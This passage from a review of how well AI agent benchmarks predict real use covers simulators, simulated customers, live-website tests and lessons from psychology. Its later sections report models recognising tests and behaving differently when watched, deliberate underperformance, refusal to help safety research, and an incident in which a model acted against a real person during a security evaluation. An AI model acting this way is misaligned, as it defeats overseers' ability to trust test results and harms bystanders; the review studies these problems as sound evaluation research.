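The pattern was similar when an AI agent chose the actions itself. The camera caught brief failures in 12 of 32 trials, but none remained after the lamps had settled. In an office and a second home, with different equipment, the software's reports and the final state agreed with the simulator's passes in all 200 trials. The cameras there couldn't time events shorter than a second, so they might have missed brief failures.

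Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict which passes would fail. They estimated failure rates from earlier trials and applied them to a new situation, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. Their forecast beat a simpler one in all 11 sessions. But a plain table of each device's past delays did better than their forecast in seven of the eight later sessions, when the researchers kept the lighting steady. Measuring the actual devices may be more useful than modeling the simulator's errors, at least while conditions stay the same.

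Simulated and real success rates matched exactly when judged by the lamps' final state, but not when judged by their state a fraction of a second after the command. The study compared individual passes and failures, and did not test whether the simulator ranks AI models correctly.

### Language models playing the customer

Two research teams have replaced the simulated users in τ-bench with people. τ-bench is a customer-service test from 2024 in which an agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent can search and alter a database and must follow the company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer, and an automatic grader checks whether the database ends up exactly as it should.

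This grader can pass agents that should fail. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, probably because the correct response to some requests is to refuse them and leave the database unchanged.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent was GPT-4o throughout, and it attempted all 115 retail tasks. It succeeded in 67.0% of them when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake a gain of nearly nine percentage points for an improvement in the agent.

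They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen these by running each task five times with a simulated customer and picking three at every success rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points, so the average success rate with the simulated customer was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks reasonably close.

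The agent's success rates with simulated customers and with Americans differed much more when tasks were separated by difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and only 39.0% with Americans. The average absolute gap across difficulty levels was 15.1 points. As in virtual shop A, errors in opposite directions had largely cancelled out in the overall average.

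The way the researchers chose the hardest tasks probably explains part of the gap on them. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about once in three attempts. Some of the tasks labelled 0% were therefore probably easier than they looked, and the agent would have done better on them in fresh simulated runs too. The same kind of luck can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% on the full set of retail tasks, so fresh runs should score slightly above 60%. But that drop was measured on only three tasks.

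Simulated customers also represented some groups better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was nearly 19 points. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for Standard American English and 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

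Models playing the customer used polite phrases in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people in the same role, and asked questions about twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone in 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with models.

The participants were following a script, which complicates the comparison because one who forgot part of it could make the agent fail. Some of these failures are realistic, since real customers also leave things out and misunderstand. But unlike real customers, the participants had to remember someone else's request.

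Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with 451 people, 31 simulated users and all 165 retail and airline tasks. Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. The highest of 31 results is probably partly due to luck, but the agent scored higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer than it did with people. It scored lower with four models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate people, apparently because those models followed the script poorly.

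The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving it full details early and seldom complaining. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic customers. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a model to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

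The human participants also said whether they thought the agent had succeeded, and their answers were almost unrelated to the automatic grade. They reported success in about 71% of the conversations that the grader failed and 67% of those it passed. Customers can't see the database, so some may have believed that the agent had issued a refund when it hadn't. The grader may also fail a solution that a customer would accept. A company needs both kinds of evidence because either kind of failure would cost it money.

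In both studies, success rates with simulated users differed from those with people, but neither study tested whether simulated users give the correct ranking of agents. Seshadri and colleagues used one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated their work with a second, but only to check whether the same simulated users were still the most realistic. If easier simulated users raised every agent's score by 14 points, the ranking would stay the same. It might change if some agents are much better than others at dealing with vague or impatient people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many agents, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

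### Scores on live websites

Evaluators can also test agents on real websites instead of mock ones. By early 2025, several developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues doubted that agents were so capable, so they wrote a crude program that typed a query into Google and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks.

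Human graders scored six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, while the other four completed about 30%. One of those four, Browser Use, was 31 points behind Operator, though their scores had been close on WebVoyager. Both tests used live websites, so the gap between their results came from WebVoyager's easier tasks and more lenient grading, not from any difference between mock and real sites.

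Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) got a third result for Operator in *Emergence WebVoyager*, which rewrote WebVoyager's vague tasks and set stricter grading rules. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site, so the choice of websites alone can change an overall score substantially.

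Those figures are now out of date. Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web*, a leaderboard last updated in April 2026, lists scores of 97% for an agent from the company Browser Use, 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 90% for two others. Agents have clearly improved, but developers reported most of these scores themselves and used different graders. Yutori tested four agents, including its own, in two ways, and the leaderboard includes those scores too.

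| Agent | Graded by people (%) | Graded automatically (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yutori Navigator | 78.7 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0 | 47.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0 | 59.3 |

Claude 4.5 ranks last when people grade the agents and second when a model grades them. In Xue and colleagues' own tests, however, the best version of their automatic grader gave success rates within four points of human graders' on average and ranked the top three agents in the same order. An automatic grader that ranked one set of agents well may therefore rank the next set poorly.

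The harness affects scores on live sites too. On the Princeton HAL leaderboard, one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 30% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks with a harness called SeeAct. Princeton HAL's *Browser Use* page lists 39% for the same version with another harness.

In most earlier live tests, agents only had to find information. ClawBench has them take actions such as placing orders, booking appointments and applying for jobs, in 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. A person first completes each task and identifies the final message that would commit the user to the action. When an agent tries to send that message, the software copies and blocks it, so nobody receives a false job application. An AI model then grades the agent's run by comparing it with the person's.

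Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, completing 33.3% of the 153 tasks. On 68 of the tasks, all eight models failed. Sonnet 4.6 also graded the runs, which might have favoured it, but human graders scored its same runs slightly higher, at 34.6%. The results date from April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% of ClawBench's tasks, although OpenAI had reported 93% on Online-Mind2Web. Both tests use live sites, so realism alone can't explain the difference. The tasks differed, and OpenAI used its own system for controlling a computer, while ClawBench ran every model in the same harness. In that harness, GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 actions per task and often ended the session itself.

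Many of the other models reached the last page but did not press the button to place the order. ClawBench counts this as failure, as would a user who wanted the order placed, but a developer may want an agent to stop and check before it spends somebody's money. The score does not distinguish inability from caution, and a company deciding whether to use an agent would want to know which one caused the failure.

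Zhang and colleagues conclude that success on earlier tests does not carry over to everyday tasks on live websites. Sonnet 4.6 did score much higher on the earlier tests, so a high score there is a poor guide to success on ClawBench. But the tasks changed along with the websites, so the results can't show how much of the drop comes from the sites being real. To find out, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks on a live site and a copy of it, as Kafri and colleagues did with their shopping mall. None of these web studies made that comparison.

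### Why a live score is hard to repeat

Live tests go out of date quickly. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from an older collection and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contained fixed dates that later passed. Evaluators replaced these with their own dates, often without saying how they chose them. The choice affects a task's difficulty, because an agent has to click through more of a calendar to reach a date eight months away than one next week.

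The same task can also differ between two evaluators on the same day. Akkil and colleagues point out that a sports site may show different menus in different countries, and that European visitors may first have to respond to a cookie notice. If the task is to find a locksmith who is open now, the answer depends on the hour. Some instructions are also ambiguous. A task to book a hotel may only mean finding one, so two graders could reasonably disagree about whether an agent that stops before paying has completed it.

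Other failures occur because websites block agents. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tried to open the home pages of 555 merchant sites with two programs that identified themselves as automated. At 105 sites (19%), neither program could read the page. The proportion was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

Even a readable page may not contain what the agent needs. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose website gave a nightly rate but did not mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget could not tell whether the stay was affordable. When they assessed 330 online shops, they could work out the full price at only 18. An agent that gives up on such a site may be doing the right thing.

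Evaluators tend to leave out the sites and tasks most likely to block agents. Xue and colleagues removed sites with strong protection against bots, and the ClawBench team removed tasks that required a code sent to a phone or an identity check. This makes scores fairer to the agents but overstates how well they would do in daily use. If an agent completed 90% of tasks on sites that let it in, but 19% of sites blocked it, it would complete only about 73% of all tasks. The real loss could be smaller, because an agent that works inside a person's own browser may get into sites that block bots that identify themselves.

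Mock sites can reproduce some of this change under controlled conditions. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web. The 231 goals are the same in every design, so any difference in an agent's score between designs must come from the design or from chance. Agents that worked from images of the page were sensitive to the design changes, and agents that worked from the page's text became less adaptable after training on a single design. The experiments used open models, some of them small, and did not establish whether an agent that handles all six designs also does better on live sites.

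## Which lessons carry over from people to AI agents

Psychologists were checking virtual shops and driving simulators against real life long before anyone built mock websites for AI agents. Their lessons are safest to apply to agents when they depend only on how measurement works, because then it doesn't matter who or what takes the test. Applying a lesson is less safe if it depends on something about people, such as having bodies or knowing that a psychologist is watching.

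### Agreement between two benchmarks

A virtual test's agreement with a paper test is limited evidence that it predicts everyday performance, and the same is true of agreement between AI benchmarks. Even if agents' scores on a new mock shopping site closely match their scores on an older benchmark that predicts real use moderately well, the new site may be a very good guide to real use or no guide at all.

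*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) similarly concludes that even if a good study supports each step of an argument, the studies together don't support the whole argument if they concern different systems, tasks or users. For example, evaluators might take a model's high test scores as a sign of general reasoning, expect a product built on the model to do a professional job, expect human reviewers to catch its remaining mistakes, and then approve it for use. In the case of legal research tools, some companies advertised their products as free of invented information because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found invented information in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

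The VRFCAT agreed closely with a cognitive battery but not closely with ratings of daily life. This gap seems similar to the one in Reynolds's example, although the parallel is an inference and that example is legal work.

Mixing strong and weak models can also exaggerate the agreement between two benchmarks, just as mixing patients and healthy people can exaggerate the agreement between two clinical tests. Suppose an evaluator compares ten old models with ten new ones, and the new ones average four standard deviations higher on both benchmarks. By the formula used for the virtual library, that gap alone would produce a correlation of 0.8, even if the two benchmarks' rankings of the new models were unrelated. A company choosing between new models needs the correlation among those models alone.

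Comparisons with real use are less common than they should be. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many of the reported differences could be due to chance. The review covers few of today's agent tests, which may do better.

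### Realistic looks and separate checks

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) warn in *AI Sandboxes* that a simulation can look convincing and still be wrong about what matters. For example, a realistic image of a robot hand gripping an object gives no evidence about the force of the grip. They cite Cosmos, a model that generates simulated scenes for training robots, whose developers report physical errors when objects touch. Singh and colleagues therefore want separate evidence for each aspect of the simulation that a claim depends on, such as images, timing or force.

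More elaborate driving simulators have not reliably been more valid, and the virtual mall reproduced shoppers' error scores better than their routes. For a web agent, which aspects of realism matter should depend partly on the harness. If the harness passes on only the text of a page, lifelike product photographs add nothing to the test, but an agent that works from screenshots may rely on them. This is an inference that evaluators could test by changing only the photographs.

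Singh and colleagues also separate repeatability from transfer, which is how well results in the sandbox match results in real use. A mock site may rank agents in the same order every time, even if that order is different in real use. SIMPLER, a robotics method, checks for this by running the same control programs on paired real and simulated tasks and comparing the rankings. Agreement supports using the simulator to compare programs on similar tasks, but it doesn't establish that the robot is safe around people.

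### Local claims and deployment claims

A local claim describes what happened in the sandbox, and a deployment claim extends it to real use. Singh and colleagues propose that evaluators list every kind of evidence a claim needs, grade each as strong, moderate, weak or absent, and limit the claim's strength to the lowest grade.

One of their examples is an agent that does well in sandboxes such as WebArena. The table gives their grades for a test that left out hidden hostile instructions and actions that can't be undone.

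| Kind of evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | Strong |
| Ability to repeat the test | Strong |
| Behaviour when a page contains hidden hostile instructions | Weak |
| Match between consequences in the sandbox and in real use | Weak |
| Limits on what the agent can do with real accounts | Absent |

The records can support the claim that the agent completed its tasks in the sandbox, but not that it would be safe with somebody's real accounts. The second claim requires a kind of evidence that is missing and that more sandbox tasks would not provide.

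The rule also works for virtual tests of people, though Singh and colleagues don't apply it to them. The VRFCAT's log is strong evidence that a patient finished the simulated trip in 775 seconds. To claim that the patient can shop alone, we also need evidence linking the test to daily life, and that evidence is weak.

The grades are judgements, and two careful reviewers could disagree about them or about which kinds of evidence a claim needs. Singh and colleagues say evaluators must not drop a requirement because its grade is inconvenient, but evaluators could still do so. Grading also doesn't give the probability that an agent is safe. It is mainly useful for identifying what to measure next.

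### Failures caused by the interface

A person who struggles with the joystick in a virtual shop may appear unable to plan, and AI agents can fail for similar reasons. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists several. A provider's content filter may reject a request before the model can answer it. The harness may shorten a long record by deleting early steps, including one the model needs later. It may also fail to recognise a tool command because of how the model wrote it. A grader that checks only the final answer would count all of these as failures by the model.

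Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model. They suggest testing the ability to follow the format separately and allowing retries. Psychologists do something similar when they give people a tutorial on the controls before a virtual test.

Mistakes caused by the joystick in a virtual shop are weak evidence of how a person would manage in a real one, where they don't use a joystick. A software agent, however, may use the same harness on a live site as in the test, and the same failure would then affect customers. Evaluators comparing models should therefore separate out failures caused by the harness, while a company choosing a finished product should count them.

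### The case for controlled sandboxes

Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction between a model and a complete system. If two models score 62 and 58 with the same harness and conditions, the difference is evidence about the models in that setup. If each model ran in a harness designed for it, the scores compare complete systems. A robustness test would run one model or system under several conditions to see whether its score stays about the same. Zhu and colleagues want separate rankings for models and systems, because the best model in a shared harness may not be part of the best system.

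A controlled test is like a wind tunnel. Engineers can compare two wing shapes fairly if the airflow is the same for both, but the result may not predict how either will perform in untested conditions.

They also address the objection that sandboxes sacrifice ecological validity. They accept that a sandbox may leave out features of real use, but argue that comparing models requires matched conditions rather than complete realism, and they regard controlled and live tests as complementary. This argument resembles Banaji and Crowder's defence of laboratory research on memory, and it is convincing for a researcher who wants to know whether a change to a model improved it. But a buyer can't tell from it whether the model that performs best on a mock site will also perform best on the live one.

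Zhu and colleagues also cite WebArena as proof that a sandbox can be both realistic and repeatable. Its sites resemble real ones, but its grading, though repeatable, was often wrong, and the resemblance doesn't show that an agent's score predicts how it will perform on real sites.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that when a benchmark is updated, evaluators run some of the same agents on the old and new versions and check whether scores shift evenly and rankings stay the same. Evaluators could use the same method to compare a mock site with the live site it copies. If scores shifted evenly and rankings stayed the same, the mock site would have relative validity.

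### Human abilities as a profile for machines

Some researchers take an approach closer to psychology's construct-led tests. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychometrics and cognitive science to list 18 basic capabilities, covering memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills.

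A language model rates how much of each capability a benchmark question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level that few people reach). The researchers then estimate an AI system's capabilities from which questions it gets right. They compare this to high jumping, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres helps predict the result at any height, but knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts is little help in predicting the next jump. The researchers also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability is for their work, and combined the answers with profiles of six AI systems to estimate which work would suit each system.

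Unlike the high-jump comparison, these estimates leave out how much of a capability a task requires. The employees rated only how important each capability is, so a system could get a good suitability score and still fall short of what the job needs. The researchers also validated the method on synthetic agents, which tests whether it can recover capabilities but not whether profiles predict success at work. They say the profiles can help in choosing tasks for a trial but can't replace one. The modest link between paper tests and everyday ability supports that caution.

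Prunty and colleagues also explain why evaluators shouldn't simply give human tests to AI systems. The designers of those tests assumed that test-takers would have the basic abilities nearly all human adults share. An examiner can assume that a person who compares train fares correctly can also find the button that buys the ticket. An AI system may compare the fares correctly but fail at the easier step of finding the button.

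### One agent and many runs

A psychologist can test a patient only a few times, whereas evaluators can run an agent thousands of times and reset it after each run, so it does not tire or remember earlier runs. They can also change one thing about an agent and compare the result with an unchanged copy. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that this is impossible with people, so researchers must use a comparison group or the person's own earlier record.

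But repeated runs remove only some of the uncertainty. Suppose an agent completes 60% of 152 tasks. If it has a 60% chance of completing each task, enough runs will make the estimate as precise as needed. If it always completes the same 91 tasks and fails the other 61, the 95% margin of error for its success rate on similar new tasks stays at about eight percentage points in either direction, no matter how many runs are done. Only writing more tasks will reduce it.

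Thousands of runs of one model still sample only that model. Ruth's T-score of 42 shows where she stands among healthy adults, but an agent's 60% describes only one model in one setup. Evaluators need to test many different agents to find out whether a mock site ranks them correctly. With only six agents, a correlation of 0.60 between mock and live scores would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.95. Even that interval may be too narrow, because models from the same developer can share training data and tend to fail in similar ways.

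Validation results also go out of date faster for AI agents than for people. People with schizophrenia have not changed much since Keefe's team tested the VRFCAT in 2016, so that study is still informative about patients today. But a comparison of last year's agents on mock and live sites might not hold for newer ones. Evaluators could check by repeating a small part of the comparison with each new generation of models.

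### Practice and training data

Practice is a larger problem with AI than with patients, because a developer may have trained a model on the test itself or on thousands of similar environments. Singh and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep some tasks private, change them regularly and report how much worse agents do on them than on the public ones.

Training on similar tasks can be legitimate. Someone who has used the same supermarket for twenty years will shop there quickly, and that is a real ability. It misleads an evaluator only if they treat it as evidence of how well that person would shop in an unfamiliar supermarket. Similarly, an agent trained on copies of one booking site may be a good choice for that site but a poor one for others.

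Training data also makes humanlike answers harder to interpret. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and less anxious after a relaxation exercise. The model could have learned from its training text how people answer in these situations, without having any state that resembles anxiety. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation.

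### People who know they are taking a test

Patients know that the shop on the tablet is simulated, and this knowledge can affect their results. The psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let participants work out what an experimenter expects. Participants may then behave as expected.

Clinicians also have to consider whether a patient is trying. Schulz and Scheuber describe a memory test that checks this, with two possible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 15 or lower out of 50 only about three times in a thousand, so a patient who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Schulz and Scheuber argue that studies of machines need the same kind of separate check before anyone interprets a score.

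### Models that recognise a test

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, but they don't always say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity as a measure of how test-like a prompt appears to the model, then applied it to new prompts from real conversations and from a test of honesty. At the point in each model where the measure worked best, it was higher for a random test prompt than for a random real one at least 70% of the time.

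Yet at least 94% of each model's answers to the honesty test gave no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers did (correlations were below 0.19). An evaluator who counts only explicit remarks may therefore miss many cases in which a model recognises a test. However, the honesty questions differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so the measure may have detected some of those differences rather than test recognition.

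*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that test recognition is probably several partly related things rather than a single trait. A model might be able to identify a test when asked, have internal activity that distinguishes tests from other situations, mention the test unprompted, or change its behaviour because of it, but only the change in behaviour directly distorts a result.

Recognising a test does sometimes change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' internal activity to raise or lower their awareness of being tested. This changed behaviour relevant to safety, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that every model behaves a little worse in real use.

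Telling a model that it is in real use may not help. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the standing instructions and the style of the prompts. It found that instructions describing real use did not reliably convince models that they had real users, because the style of the prompts could outweigh them. With no standing instructions, models were at least as likely to indicate that they were in a test. The title's explanation, that models misbehave to please researchers, is close to Orne's idea. If it is right, a test could make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use.

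Evaluators also need to know which features let a model recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, collected records of its staff using an AI coding assistant for real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes running these real tasks and invented test scenarios in simulated environments. If a model identifies even the real tasks as tests, the environment is probably the cause. If it identifies only the invented ones, the scenarios need improvement. The physical mock-up of a shop served a similar purpose in the stroke study.

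### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against a real person who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people involved as part of the exercise, so AISI's researchers wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

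Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation and added information that the person was real and unconnected with the test. This made the model more likely to say, when asked directly, that going ahead would harm a real person, but no less likely to go ahead. A model's answers about a situation can therefore be a poor guide to how it will act in that situation.

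The replay was a simulation, so the model may have doubted the new information. Järviniemi and colleagues left another model out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says the situation is simulated. Some models also say they are in a simulation during real use, and the original incident involved a real person.

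### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Schulz and Scheuber distinguish what a machine can do when a situation calls for it (its abilities) from what it does when those abilities are intact (its dispositions). Functional capacity and everyday behaviour differ in much the same way. For example, an agent may be able to ask permission before spending money but not do so.

The evidence on both people and models suggests that tests of ability and tests of tendency need different kinds of realism. The table applies this inference to a hypothetical shopping agent.

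| Question | What has to be realistic | What can be obviously artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Can it order the cheapest suitable kettle? | Search results, stock, menus and checkout | The shop's name and the money |
| Will it go over budget without asking? | The customer's messages, the account and the apparent cost of a mistake | Details of the menus that don't affect the choice |

In the ability test, recognising the mock shop usually does no harm, provided the agent still tries. Evaluators can help by stating the task clearly and giving the agent enough time and suitable tools. The main danger is that the agent deliberately underperforms, so the clinicians' checks on effort are relevant. A successful run is good evidence that the agent can do the task under those conditions, whatever it knew about the test.

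The tendency test can give a misleading result if the agent recognizes that it is being tested. The agent may overspend because the money is obviously fake, or ask permission because it suspects that someone is checking. AISI tested whether models would undermine AI safety research and found that two newer models refused to help with such research much less often than earlier ones did. But it could not rule out that models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated, and it had tested only a limited number of scenarios. Clear instructions can also spoil the tendency test. If the agent is told to ask before overspending, the test shows whether it follows that instruction, not what it would do without one.

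Evaluators can't always test an agent in the real world because some tests would be too dangerous, just as a driving examiner can't have a pedestrian step in front of a patient's car. They could instead compare the agent's behaviour in the simulation with records of its supervised everyday work, including how often it exceeds its instructions or asks before taking an expensive step. Rare and dangerous behaviour may never appear in those records. But if an agent's ordinary habits differ between the simulation and real work, evaluators have little reason to think the simulation shows how it would behave in a real emergency.
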